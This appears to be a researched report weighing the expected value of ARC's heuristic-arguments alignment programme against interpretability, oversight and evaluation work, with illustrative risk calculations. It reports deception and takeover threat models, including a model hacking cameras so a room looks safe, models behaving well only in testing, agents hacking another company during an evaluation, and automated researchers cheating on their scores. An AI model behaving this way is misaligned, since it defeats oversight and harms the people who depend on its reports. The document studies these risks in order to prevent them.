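# The expected value of ARC's heuristic-arguments programme compared with empirical alignment research

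## ARC's programme and the research it is compared with

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Most alignment researchers run experiments on existing models. They change the training, look inside the network, watch what the model does and adjust. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit, works mostly on theory. Its researchers want to explain mathematically why a neural network behaves as it does, well enough to predict failures that no test has found. The attempt may well fail, and ARC's director gives its most ambitious goals about a 10% chance of success. People deciding whether to put money or a career into this work therefore have to compare it with research that is more likely to produce results, though smaller ones.

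### The organisation

Paul Christiano founded ARC in April 2021, after running the language model alignment team at OpenAI. In *Announcing the alignment research center* (2021), he described it as a new non-profit for "intent alignment", meaning work on what a system is trying to do rather than how competently it does it. In its first years, ARC did theoretical research and also had a group, ARC Evals, that tested what AI models can do. In December 2023, METR announced that this group was leaving ARC to become a separate non-profit under the name METR. The theoretical research remained at ARC.

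NIST, the US government's standards agency, appointed Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2026 he announced that he had returned to ARC as executive director, with Jacob Hilton remaining as vice-president of research, and that ARC's agenda would be his main focus for six months. He still advises the institute's successor, and in September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI. ARC is very small for its field. In September 2026 it listed five full-time researchers, including Christiano, and one person in operations.

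The Alignment Research Center (ARC) differs from the groups it is compared with in its approach as well as its subject. Its researchers reject a method as soon as they can think of any plausible story in which it eventually breaks down. This lets them discard most ideas without building anything, and so get through many ideas quickly. ARC acknowledges that they may also throw out methods that would have worked on realistic models because of some helpful structure that a worst-case analysis ignores.

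The first technical report from this work, in December 2021, was about eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report information it has. Suppose an AI system guards a room and its owners judge the result through cameras. The system can keep the room safe, or it can hack the cameras so that the room looks safe. The owners see the same picture either way, so if they reward good pictures, they reward both. The system may still carry information about which happened. Eliciting latent knowledge would mean training it to report that information rather than what a person watching the cameras would believe. ARC has since come to think that the most promising way to do this is through explanations of what happens inside the network.

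### Heuristic arguments

Ideally such an explanation would be a proof, but proofs are infeasible for large networks, so ARC aims for heuristic arguments, a weaker form of reasoning that mathematicians routinely use. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity from the structure of a computation without proving the result. It relies on assumptions, such as independence, that further arguments can revise.

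Twin primes are the standard illustration. These are primes two apart, such as 11 and 13, and nobody has proved that there are infinitely many of them. By the prime number theorem, about 1/ln n of the numbers near n are prime. If one presumes that "n is prime" and "n + 2 is prime" are independent, then about 1/(ln n)² of the numbers near n begin a twin pair, or roughly one in 430 near a billion. The sum of 1/(ln n)² over all n is infinite, so by this argument there are infinitely many twin primes.

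The presumption of independence is false as it stands. If n is an odd prime, then n + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. It is also more likely than an average number to be a multiple of 3, which reduces that chance by a quarter. Correcting for divisibility by every prime in this way multiplies the first estimate by about 1.32 and leaves the conclusion unchanged. In other cases, a correction changes the conclusion. The same uncorrected argument applied to n and n + 1 predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers that are both prime, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

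Michael Winer, a physicist who is now a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), openly acknowledges this weakness in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account of the current agenda. ARC accepts that heuristic arguments can fail, but claims that whenever one does, a more sophisticated argument exists that would explain the failure. This is the no-coincidence principle, which holds that if a computation does something wildly improbable according to a heuristic argument, there is a structural reason for it. One of Winer's examples is a random reversible circuit, which shuffles strings of N bits without losing information. If such circuits behave like random shuffles, the chance that one of them leaves every string where it was is 1 in (2^N)!, which is already 1 in 40,320 for three bits. Anyone who comes across a larger circuit that does this should look for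 a reason, such as the second half undoing the first, and expect to find one.

The principle draws on earlier thinking in mathematics. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, has asked why mathematicians sometimes believe that unproved statements are probably true, and the Alignment Research Center has taken up this question in its own writing. For neural networks, however, the principle is still an unproved working belief.

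### Sampling and mechanistic estimates

The usual way to find out how a network behaves is to run it on a sample of inputs and average the results. ARC wants to replace this with a mechanistic estimate, which is derived from the network's weights without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles sampled behaviour. The rule also applies to parts of the network, so if two neurons have risen and fallen together on a hundred inputs, a mechanistic estimate cannot rely on them doing so on the next one. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", and Winer warns readers that his account won't give them a complete sense of the word. He explains it mainly through an example from number theory.

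Suppose we want to know what fraction of the numbers from 1 to 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. Repeated factors count separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and let S be the average of λ over the range. The fraction is (1 + S)/2.

A sampler picks m numbers at random, works out λ for each and divides the total by m. Suppose m is 1,000, and λ is 1 for 520 of the numbers and −1 for the other 480. The total is 40, so the estimate of S is 40/1,000, or 0.04. This assumes that the rest of the billion numbers resemble the sample.

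The mechanistic estimator starts from two heuristic assumptions, that λ is +1 about half the time and that its value at one number gives no information about its value at another, so its initial estimate of S is zero. Checking a number determines only that number's contribution to S. After the same thousand checks the total is still 40, but the estimator divides it by 2³⁰, which gives an estimate of about 0.00000004. The two formulas differ only in what they divide by. If the assumptions hold, the mechanistic estimate is much more accurate, because the true S will typically lie within a few hundred-thousandths of zero, whereas an estimate from a sample of a thousand will be off by about 0.03 through chance alone.

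A mechanistic estimate can be very inaccurate if its assumptions do not hold. *Competing with sampling*, the 2025 post in which ARC set out this line of work, gives the extreme case. A network outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs tested, but a simple heuristic argument has suggested an average of 0. A sampler concludes that the average is 1. A mechanistic estimator must answer with a hundred divided by the number of possible inputs, which is practically zero, and it may move to 1 only when someone supplies an explanation of why the network always outputs 1. This restriction would be perverse for most purposes. The reason to want it is that training has optimised the network to look good to the people testing it, so a deceptive network would also behave well in tests.

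For an actual network, the simplest mechanistic estimates work forward layer by layer. Suppose the inputs follow a known bell curve, and a neuron passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. One can then use calculus to find the neuron's average output (about 0.40 for a standard bell curve) without running any inputs. One can calculate the spread of its outputs and the correlations between neurons in the same way. One then assumes that the first layer's outputs follow a bell curve with those averages, spreads and correlations, and repeats the calculation for each later layer. This assumption introduces errors, which ARC's method for multilayer perceptrons, the plainest kind of neural network, reduces by also tracking finer features of the distribution, called cumulants, such as how lopsided it is.

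### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that, for any architecture, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling on typical random settings of the weights, given the same amount of computation. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle.

*Competing with sampling* has a more demanding version of the conjecture that covers every setting of the weights, including those that training produces. If ε is the tolerated error, averaging 1/ε² runs of the network gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the network's output. The conjecture is that every architecture has a mechanistic estimator that is at least as accurate and takes no longer, up to a constant factor, provided that it receives the weights and an explanation of them. The explanation can be no longer than the weights, again up to a constant factor. To prevent it from simply stating the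 answer, ARC requires the estimates to be good on average over a random choice from a large family of questions about the same network.

A simple example suggests why a heuristic estimator with the right explanation could match sampling without more computation. A circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, but a naive heuristic argument gives an estimate of 50%. Sampling would reveal the gap after about 10,000 runs. By the no-coincidence principle, a gap that size has a cause. Perhaps several parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, in which case an explanation that identifies the reuse lets the estimator deduce the 49%. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and 49% of the 1,024 ways to set them happen to give a 1. There is no deeper reason for that percentage, but an estimator that uses the fact that only ten bits matter can check all 1,024 cases, which is far fewer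 than 10,000.

An estimator that only matched sampling would be a small gain for the effort, since everyone can already sample. ARC hopes that an estimator that does at least as well as sampling on every network will do much better on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained networks.

The conjecture as stated is only that an explanation exists, not that it can be found. In a further version, the search for the explanation runs alongside training, at a cost proportional to that of training. If the two cost the same, a developer would pay twice as much for a model with an explanation as for the model alone. *Competing with sampling* calls that a small price for avoiding catastrophe, though a company racing its competitors might disagree.

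### The hoped-for pipeline

Winer describes how these pieces would fit together to align a powerful model:

1. Monitor the training run and detect structure as it enters the weights.
2. Convert that structure into advice, in effect an explanation, that improves a mechanistic estimator of the model's behaviour.
3. Give the estimator a description of the inputs that the model will meet, and estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour. Winer counts both direct harms, such as a coup, and indirect ones, such as sabotaging the training of a successor model that then carries out the coup.
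4. Train the model against this estimate until the number is acceptably small.

The first step has to happen during training because studying the finished network might be hopeless in the worst case. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from the code beyond what the program does when run, and a network's weights might end up scrambled in this way. Someone who had watched the weights form would have a record of what went into them. Winer hopes that every fact the model learns also passes into the advice, so that a harmful plan based on chemistry no human knows would still raise the estimate.

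ARC allows sampling in the third step, because nobody can deduce from first principles facts such as how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework. Unlike the model, the outside world has not been under heavy pressure to look good to the model's testers, so it is safe to learn about the world from examples as long as the analysis of the model stays mechanistic. ARC has spent little time on this step or on specifying what behaviour the training should reward, and the pipeline is for now a plan with large gaps.

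Step three centres on what ARC calls low probability estimation, which means estimating how often a model produces some rare kind of output, including a kind that has never appeared in any test. These estimates would let developers train against failures that are too rare to wait for.

Sampling is bad at estimating the probability of rare failures. A thousand test runs without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.3%, but a model that millions of people use will encounter one-in-a-million situations every day. *Competing with sampling* gives a toy case of how understanding a network's structure could help. In it, a catastrophe happens only when three conditions hold at once. Each has a one-in-a-million chance, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent, so the chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need around 10¹⁸ runs to estimate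 this. A researcher who knows the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately and multiply them, which takes about three million runs.

A second application is mechanistic anomaly detection, the attempt to detect when a model's output looks good for a different reason from the usual one. In the guarded room, for instance, the cameras might show nothing wrong because somebody hacked them and not because the room is safe. If this worked, it would help against both deception and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task), but Winer says nobody has yet turned the idea into a precise conjecture.

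### Interpretability, oversight and evaluation

According to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), an account of a visit made at Winer's invitation, ARC had a reputation for being unusually abstract, while other safety research seemed more concrete and approachable. This report compares ARC's programme with three kinds of that other research, called empirical agendas here because they advance through experiments on existing models.

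Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained network. Researchers now commonly train a small classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal activity, for example to find out whether the model internally distinguishes true statements from false ones even when its answers do not. Most interpretability research aims for a partial understanding that a person can hold in mind, whereas ARC expects its explanations to be about as large as the network and perhaps just as unreadable, and intends them to be used by an algorithm. But some interpretability researchers want explanations strong enough to train against, and Christiano regards that work as close to ARC's and thinks it should be judged the same way.

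Oversight means checking what a model does, during training or in use, and acting on the result. For example, a developer might prompt a second language model to read a deployed model's actions and flag suspicious ones for a person to review. Companies can run such overseers today, but a model cleverer than its overseer may learn to fool it. ARC would need overseers too, since in the scheme that *Competing with sampling* starts from, a team of language models decides which outputs count as catastrophic.

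Evaluation means setting a model tasks and recording how it does. METR, which began inside ARC, builds difficult tasks to measure what AI agents can do without help, and government bodies test frontier models for capabilities that bear on national security. An evaluation is a sample in the sense used above. It shows what the model did on those tasks on those occasions, and using it to predict what the model will do elsewhere requires the assumption that a mechanistic estimate would avoid. Evaluation's major advantage is that it can produce results within weeks.

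### Expected value and the next researcher

Expected value is the usual measure for comparing a long shot with steadier work. It is the probability of each outcome times its payoff, added up over the possible outcomes. Suppose one hypothetical project has a 5% chance of lowering the risk of an AI catastrophe by 6 percentage points and otherwise achieves nothing, while another has an 80% chance of lowering it by 0.3 points. Their expected values are 0.30 and 0.24 points, so the first is slightly ahead. It would fall behind if its chance of success were 3%, and few people can tell a 3% chance from a 5% chance when the event has no precedent. Neither a low probability of success nor a large payoff is therefore enough to decide how ARC's programme compares with the alternatives.

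Funders placing a sum of money and graduates choosing a career need to know marginal value, the good done by the next dollar or researcher, rather than the average good done so far, because they aren't choosing between the whole of ARC and the whole of interpretability. The two values can differ widely. If twenty people have together lowered a risk by one percentage point (again an invented figure), the average is 0.05 points each, but the first five may have achieved nearly all of that reduction, and a twenty-first might add next to nothing. The next person can also add more than the average, when a team has more good problems than people to work on them.

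ARC seems to be in both positions, depending on the problem. Winer calls building mechanistic estimators for new architectures "extremely parallelizable". One academic can work on transformers and another on Turing machines, and ARC learns something from each. The work on real-world data currently requires too much background for ARC to hand it out. Very few people know both ARC's methods and the wider field well enough to work on what the training should reward. Winer calls that question the most neglected part of the agenda, and he was still preparing to start on it. When Christiano announced his return, he was first trying to hire a chief of staff and someone to lead on automation, with a hiring round for researchers to follow within a few months.

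## An explicit estimate of the programme's value

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives numerical estimates to explain why he rejoined the organisation. He guesses that the alignment and monitoring techniques now in use or under development have a 20–30% chance of breaking down before anyone builds broadly superhuman AI. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before such AI makes ARC's researchers obsolete. Success would greatly reduce takeover risk, the probability that AI systems escape human control and take power. Including some smaller ways the work could help, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will cut this risk by "a couple percent", for example from 20% to 19.6%.

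To reach the ambitious goals, ARC would have to automatically and efficiently find explanations of trained models, including models trained on real-world data, and use those explanations to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. Christiano has in mind questions that should be easy for anyone who understands how the model works.

The "couple percent" is a relative reduction in risk. A fall from 20% to 19.6% cuts the risk by 2%, or 0.4 percentage points. Reading the figure as a fall from 20% to 18% would overstate the programme's value fivefold.

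On Christiano's figures, the main route could be worth at most about 2 percentage points. A 10% chance of removing a 20% risk is worth that much only if success would remove all of the risk and nobody else could have succeeded in ARC's place. His estimate is a fifth of that, because success would leave some risk in place and some of the success might have come without ARC. He doesn't say how much he allows for each.

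### The estimate as a product

The estimate becomes easier to examine as a product of three terms:

cut in takeover risk = (takeover risk from the futures in which the programme matters) × (share of that risk that success removes) × (rise in the chance of success due to ARC's work)

Christiano presents ARC's approach as a backup plan in case existing methods break down, so the first term is the chance of a breakdown multiplied by the chance of a takeover if one happens. He published a range for the chance of a breakdown but no figures for the other factors. The values below for those factors are illustrative, and many other sets would give the same total:

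- Existing methods break down with a probability of 25%, the middle of Christiano's range.
- If they do, AI systems take over with a probability of 40%. The first term is then 25% × 40% = 10%.
- Success removes 80% of that risk, so it is worth 8 percentage points.
- ARC's work raises the chance of success by 5 points, from 5% without ARC to 10% with it. Five per cent of 8 points is 0.4 points.

In this set, breakdowns account for half of the 20% takeover risk. The other 10 percentage points come from the 75% of futures in which existing methods could have worked, so the chance of takeover in those futures is about 13%.

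Changing one term at a time, with the others held at the values above, gives these equally illustrative results:

| Term | Starting value | Lower value and resulting cut | Higher value and resulting cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breakdown | 25% | 20%: 0.32 points | 30%: 0.48 points |
| Chance of takeover after a breakdown | 40% | 20%: 0.20 points | 60%: 0.60 points |
| Share of the risk that success removes | 80% | 40%: 0.20 points | 100%: 0.50 points |
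| Rise in the chance of success | 5 points | 1 point: 0.08 points | 10 points: 0.80 points |

The estimate hardly changes across Christiano's whole published range for a breakdown. It depends most on the rise in the chance of success, for which one plausible value could be ten times another. If all four terms took their lower values, the cut would be 0.016 points, and if all took their higher values, it would be 1.8 points, more than a hundred times as much. A person could hold either set of beliefs without contradicting anything ARC has published, apart from the total.

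The product also gives a break-even point. Suppose that a rival project with similar resources would lower takeover risk by 0.1 percentage points (again an invented figure). In the illustrative set, success at ARC would lower the risk by 8 points, so ARC matches the rival if its work raises the chance of success by 0.1/8, or 1.25 percentage points. That is an eighth of the 10% chance of success that Christiano gives ARC, so ARC could match the rival even if seven in eight of its successes would have come in time without it.

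This margin depends on success being worth 8 points. If the chance of takeover after a breakdown were 20%, and success removed only 40% of the risk, success would be worth 2 points and the break-even rise would be 5 points, which equals the rise assumed above. If the rival were worth a full percentage point, ARC would need a rise of 12.5 points, more than its entire chance of success, even with the original values.

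This comparison is between whole projects. Christiano's 0.4 points are for everything ARC does over the next few years, so the comparison doesn't settle the value of the next hire.

### When existing methods break down

Christiano worries about existing methods because developers correct bad behaviour by penalising it, and a model may learn to avoid the penalty rather than the behaviour. A powerful enough model could do this by keeping people from noticing what it does, or by preventing them from regaining control once they have noticed.

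A reader objected to the 20–30% figure. Christiano had written earlier in the post that modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent, and the reader asked how methods that fail to align today's models could have a 70–80% chance of lasting until superhuman ones. Christiano replied that he counts methods as breaking down only when developers can no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. He thinks this hasn't happened yet because a few lines of defence remain between today's models and a serious risk of takeover, though he is unsure how long these will last.

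On this definition, a future without a breakdown can still end badly. Christiano thinks that developers are far from the limits of existing methods, and that a takeover could well happen that stronger use of those methods would have prevented. He calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. In such a future, the useful work is improving existing methods and getting developers to use them properly.

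Another reader asked how this fitted with his overall estimate of takeover risk, which is also about 20–30%. Christiano replied that people could survive a breakdown, either by finding new methods or by agreeing not to build AI that they can't control. The two estimates are close by coincidence. Because a breakdown might not lead to takeover, the product needs a separate factor for the chance that it does. Setting that factor to 100% would overstate ARC's value.

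The reader who had raised the first objection was still not persuaded. This reader argued that most of what the field calls alignment work is ordinary reinforcement learning (training by reward) in environments loosely associated with good behaviour, and that no technique companies now deploy has a chance of scaling much further. The reader pointed out that developers had supervised frontier models so little that they took weeks to notice the models were hacking other companies. Christiano counts such everyday measures as existing methods, and his examples include adjusting the training environments, training a model on documents about how it should behave, and having a second model monitor its traffic. He gives them better odds than the reader does, but neither offered a calculation.

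Someone who shares the reader's pessimism would put the chance of a breakdown much higher. If that chance were 90% and the other illustrative values stayed the same, the cut would be 1.44 points instead of 0.4. So pessimism about existing methods is a reason to value ARC more, unless it extends to ARC's own methods.

### What success would remove

*Returning to ARC* gives no figure for the share of takeover risk that success would remove. Christiano is confident that the share would be large, though he concedes that this shouldn't be obvious to others. He is confident because training against a mechanistic estimate could penalise a model that tells the truth only while it believes it is in training. Ordinary training would give such a model the same score as an honest one.

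Several readers doubted that explaining a model's computation would be enough. One argued that whether an employee did what her manager intended depends on the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken and how the result affected other people, none of which can be found inside the employee. By the same reasoning, nobody could tell from a network's weights whether its behaviour served anyone's intentions.

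Christiano's reply to a different reader offers a partial answer. A developer would use ARC's tools to estimate the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. This probability should jump when a takeover attempt begins, although the tools would never report that the model is trying to take over. The approach fails if the model could also fool the investigators, but the developer could then ask about a more drastic investigation, carried out after shutting down all AI. Christiano thinks that answers to such questions would provide most of what ARC wants, but he calls the idea "far from bulletproof" and says that ARC's account of how to refer to facts that nobody can observe directly is far from complete.

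The goals to which he assigns 10% also leave out a part of the plan. ARC could reach all of them and still lack a definition of the behaviour that training should reward. In his account for the Alignment Research Center, Winer expects that it will be years before anyone can test techniques for this. Developers would also have to adopt the method and pay for it. An estimate of the share removed should include these further steps, and they add up quickly. If the tools could remove 90% of the risk, but there were only a 70% chance that someone defined the target in time and a 60% chance that the leading developers then used the tools, the share would be about 38% rather than 80%. The cut in takeover risk would fall to 0.19 points. (All of these figures are illustrative.)

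The product omits some effects. One reader warned that compact explanations of how AI systems perform cognitive feats could help companies build more efficient systems, which would call for a negative term. ARC's tools could also reduce risk in futures where existing methods keep working but developers use them badly. If success removed a fifth of the 10 points of risk in those futures, a 5-point rise in the chance of success would reduce risk by another 0.1 points.

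### Whether someone else would do the work

The rise in the chance of success is the chance that somebody reaches the ambitious goals in time if ARC works on them now, minus the chance if ARC does not. Christiano writes only that ARC's work now raises the chance "significantly". The rise can't be much more than 10 percentage points, since he puts ARC's whole chance of success at 10%. A former ARC researcher puts ARC's chance of success near zero, which would make the rise near zero too.

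If ARC closed, others might still work on its problems. Christiano acknowledges that some interpretability researchers are attempting something similar. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a start-up working on alignment theory, had founded a non-profit called Sequent to pursue a portfolio of under-resourced research bets. A group like that could take over ARC's agenda, but it would first have to learn methods that very few people outside ARC know, and a success that came too late would have no value in this calculation.

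Other people might also take up the work later, once existing methods have visibly failed. Christiano argues for starting now mostly because they could do little that late. After such a failure, he expects governments and companies to gain months or years, not decades. He thinks holding back uncontrollable AI for four years would be very challenging even with dramatic evidence of danger, and less likely than not to succeed.

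He also expects the extra time to be chaotic. Immediate threats would take up most of the attention of people able to respond, leaving little for an ambitious project that nobody had yet organised. AI systems could speed up some of the work, but their strategic and conceptual research might be what he calls "slop", optimised to look good in the short term. Even very competent systems would have trouble dividing the research into parts that can be done in parallel. If they found solutions in unfamiliar areas, people might not understand those solutions quickly enough to trust them.

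Christiano expects researchers to learn little more about the problem by waiting for it to arrive, although learning more is the usual reason to wait. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. He sees no conceptually surprising step between a model that does this for reward and one that would try to take over the US government, only more capability. He also says that his 2016 essay, which gave his best guess at what transformative AI would look like, describes 2026 well, and he expects even smaller changes between now and broadly superhuman AI.

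The argument from short delays is strong and doesn't require much faith in ARC. The argument from foresight is weaker. Christiano is assessing his own 2016 essay, and he now thinks it put too much weight on new methods and too little on building scientific understanding, which he says should be the large majority of alignment work. He foresaw the technology well but, by his own account, was less accurate about which research it would require. Researchers who started after a breakdown would have less time but might choose their problems better.

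### What AI labour could replace

AI systems could reduce the value of doing this work now by more than later human researchers could. If AI systems will soon be able to do ARC's research in weeks, doing it by hand now achieves little.

ARC is trying to automate as much of its own work as it can, as quickly as possible. Its researchers already use AI extensively, and in August it was hiring an engineer to lead the effort. The job includes building better tools, making ARC's use of AI more systematic, and getting access to models and computing power.

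Some of the evidence from mathematics is encouraging. Putera quotes an account of how Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, following a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof. People gave only occasional high-level instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon. Several early attempts failed because the AI agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. An engineer at ARC could hope to solve organisational problems of this sort.

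Claude was following a proof that mathematicians already had, however, and a computer could check every step. ARC could benefit in the same way when proving that one of its estimators is accurate on random networks. But a heuristic argument is not a proof, and no existing program can certify that one is sound. ARC can compare its estimates with samples when the behaviour is common enough to sample, but not for the rare failures it most wants to predict.

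Anthropic has tested AI agents on alignment research, and *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes the first of these projects. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with feedback from a weaker one. This stands in for people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. Each method is scored on how much of the strong model's potential it recovers, so an agent can try an idea, check the score and try again.

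Anthropic concluded that automated research is already practical on problems whose outcomes can be graded in this way. The agents succeeded in some directions the researchers had expected to fail, but they also cheated on the score in ways the researchers had not anticipated. Anthropic now thinks the main bottleneck is designing evaluations that agents can work towards without overfitting, rather than coming up with ideas and testing them.

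In August, another Anthropic study covered ten kinds of alignment failure. For deception, the agents' best method closed more of the gap to perfect behaviour than experienced researchers' ideas did, without loss of capability. It also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and in a separate audit that used multi-turn conversations. This is better evidence than a high score alone, because a method that merely exploited the benchmark would probably have done worse in the audit. Anthropic has an interest in such results because it sells AI models, but these are the right kind of checks.

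Parts of ARC's agenda would suit agents of this type. ARC has launched a public contest with AIcrowd, a competition platform, to improve its estimates for random multilayer perceptrons, and agents can work towards the score used to judge entries. Agents could probably also produce estimators for many other architectures.

Agents working on ARC's problem could also cheat, as Anthropic's did. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so an agent rewarded for accuracy could hide some sampling inside a complicated estimator. The estimator would score very well but would no longer be mechanistic, which is the property ARC wanted. Someone who understands the purpose of the work would have to notice this.

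Other parts have no score that an agent could improve step by step, because nobody can state what a good answer would be. ARC has no good way to encode the structure that training puts into a network, and doesn't know in general how an estimator should use it. Winer writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.

Whether AI makes early theory redundant therefore depends on which kind of work it speeds up. Suppose, for illustration, that ARC's programme still needs three years of conceptual work, in which each step depends on the last, followed by six years of technical work. Suppose also that existing methods then break down and the world gains one extra year.

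If AI cuts the technical work to a few weeks but doesn't help with the conceptual work, a team that starts at the breakdown needs three years and fails. A team that had already done two and a half years of the conceptual work would finish with months to spare. In this case AI labour makes the early theory far more valuable, because without that theory the concepts wouldn't be ready in time for AI to do the technical work. If AI also does the conceptual work four times as fast, the team that starts late needs about nine months for it and succeeds too, so the early work was redundant. If AI speeds up neither kind of work, both teams run out of time.

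A 5-point rise in the chance of success, out of a total of 10, assumes that about half of ARC's successes would come in futures like the first. The evidence from 2026 fits that kind of future best, since agents now do well on work that someone can grade, but there is much less evidence that they can decide what to grade. However, this evidence covers only a few months, and the technology is changing fast. The agents' best method against deception beat the ideas of experienced researchers, so agents may not stay weak at conceptual work for long.

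The example also suggests that ARC should do the conceptual work now and leave the technical work to later machines, but the two are hard to separate in practice. ARC still learns something new from each estimator it builds, so stopping that work could also slow the conceptual work. ARC also needs people who can judge what the machines produce.

The comments under *Returning to ARC* give a small example of how much judging may be needed. Christiano wrote that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks, and that explaining its AlgZoo models, a collection of very small ones, would be a huge milestone. A reader replied with an AI-written summary of a tool that supposedly computes the accuracy of a 432-parameter AlgZoo network exactly from its weights. The code was private, though the reader offered to show it to ARC. An expert would have to check whether the calculation is correct,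 and then whether it counts as an explanation in ARC's sense or works only for that network. So far, AI has reduced the work of producing such claims much more than the work of checking them.

### Changes since August 2026

ARC's blog lists no newer estimate, but Christiano has since written about two of the quantities his estimate depends on. In September, Christiano (2026) said in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that there was a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He thinks AI could fully automate AI research in anywhere from several months to several years, and cites OpenAI's prediction that the necessary capabilities might exist within 18 months. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano also expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligent AI if they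 build it without more robust alignment.

Success at ARC is worth more if a breakdown is more likely to lead to takeover. But faster automation gives ARC less time and makes AI systems more likely to do the work first, so the programme adds less to the chance of success. These two effects could roughly cancel. If the chance of takeover after a breakdown rose from 40% to 60% and the programme's addition to the chance of success fell from 5 points to 3, the illustrative cut would be 0.36 points, close to its original value. If the addition fell to 1 point, the cut would be 0.12 points, barely more than the invented rival project's.

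## How likely the programme is to succeed

ARC's value depends heavily on its chance of reaching its ambitious goals, which Christiano puts at about 10%. For ARC to make AI safer in the way it hopes, four claims must all hold:

1. Surprising behaviour in a computation always has an explanation.
2. Finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour.
3. The method still works on models that have learned from real-world data.
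4. The resulting estimates are good enough to use for safety.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says how likely he thinks two of these are. He considers it "very likely to be true" that explanations exist, citing evidence from mathematics and physics. Someone who simulates billiards, for example, may be surprised that the balls gather on one side of the table. In nearly every such case, people have eventually understood the system well enough to predict the result by analysis. Neural networks are the obvious exception, since nobody can inspect the weights of GPT-5.6 and work out how often it will solve a given type of maths problem. Christiano believes that networks are much larger than the systems people have explained so far, but not different in kind.

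He gives "less than 50-50" odds that finding explanations will take a practical amount of computation. Mathematicians have found and explained thousands of patterns by hand. Gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments that train a network, now finds far more complicated patterns, and ARC hopes it can find their explanations too. Whether it can depends on how quickly the work needed to explain behaviour grows as the behaviour becomes more complicated. The history of mathematics is some evidence that this work grows slowly enough, but only for patterns much smaller than a network with a trillion weights.

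He gives no separate odds for real-world data or for the quality of the estimates. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 90% chance that explanations exist and a 45% chance that they take little enough compute, values chosen to fit his words. The chance of both is about 40%. An overall figure of 10% then implies about a one in four chance that everything else works out, including finishing before AI makes ARC's researchers obsolete.

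David Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, puts the chance that the ambitious agenda works at about 0%. He left because of his scepticism and explained his reasons in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a sequence of three posts from 2025. According to him, people at ARC usually said 10–20%. ARC supported him while he wrote the posts, and presented them on its blog.

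Matolcsi admits that he never fully understood how Christiano and Mark Xu, who had the fullest picture of the agenda, thought about it. While at ARC he volunteered to write up the plans for the public, but he kept putting it off because he could not describe them in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu. This makes him a less reliable guide to what ARC believes. It also suggests that the plan was not very clear, since he worked on it for fifteen months and still could not explain it.

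He mostly objects that ARC's aims are enormous and that it has almost nothing yet. He rarely argues that a step is impossible. He compares the project to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool while another works on the road in New York.

### Whether explanations exist

ARC's version of the no-coincidence principle includes the claim that the explanation is not much longer than the statement it explains. ARC's researchers looked for short heuristic arguments for many famous theorems and conjectures and nearly always found one. They could not find one for the Hadamard conjecture.

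The Hadamard conjecture is that, for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but a naive heuristic argument suggests that it is false. If each pair of rows had an independent chance of agreeing in exactly half of its places, the expected number of 16-by-16 grids would be far below one. These grids do exist, because four copies of a smaller grid, one with its signs reversed, make a grid of twice the size. Similar constructions account for many sizes, but nobody has found a simple reason that covers every multiple of four.

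Matolcsi points out that ARC has to believe either that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found. He calls this an awkward belief to base an alignment agenda on. ARC could hold it indefinitely, since failing to find an explanation doesn't prove that none exists. But even if one exists, people noticed this pattern long ago and still can't explain it, which counts against the claim that explanations are not much harder to find than patterns. This is only one case among many, however, and ARC could at least watch a network's structure form during training.

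Matolcsi is more worried by ARC's aim of creating a formal language for all heuristic arguments, like the one logicians have for proofs. Mathematicians have long used heuristic arguments without one. By the time he left, ARC had postponed this project to concentrate on neural networks. The matching sampling principle makes it less urgent, because an estimator for one type of network does not have to handle all of number theory.

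### Facts that come from the world

Matolcsi's biggest fear is about what he calls empirical regularities. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama". The reason lies in American history and can't be uncovered by studying the network, so anyone explaining the network has to treat the pairing as a brute fact that the model picked up from its training data.

An explanation has to take some facts for granted. But if it takes too much for granted, it could treat "the model behaves well when a prompt asks it to" as one more pattern in the data, and a deceptive model could show the same pattern. Matolcsi came to think that what an explanation may take for granted was the central question of the agenda, that ARC kept postponing it, and that the project would probably fail on it.

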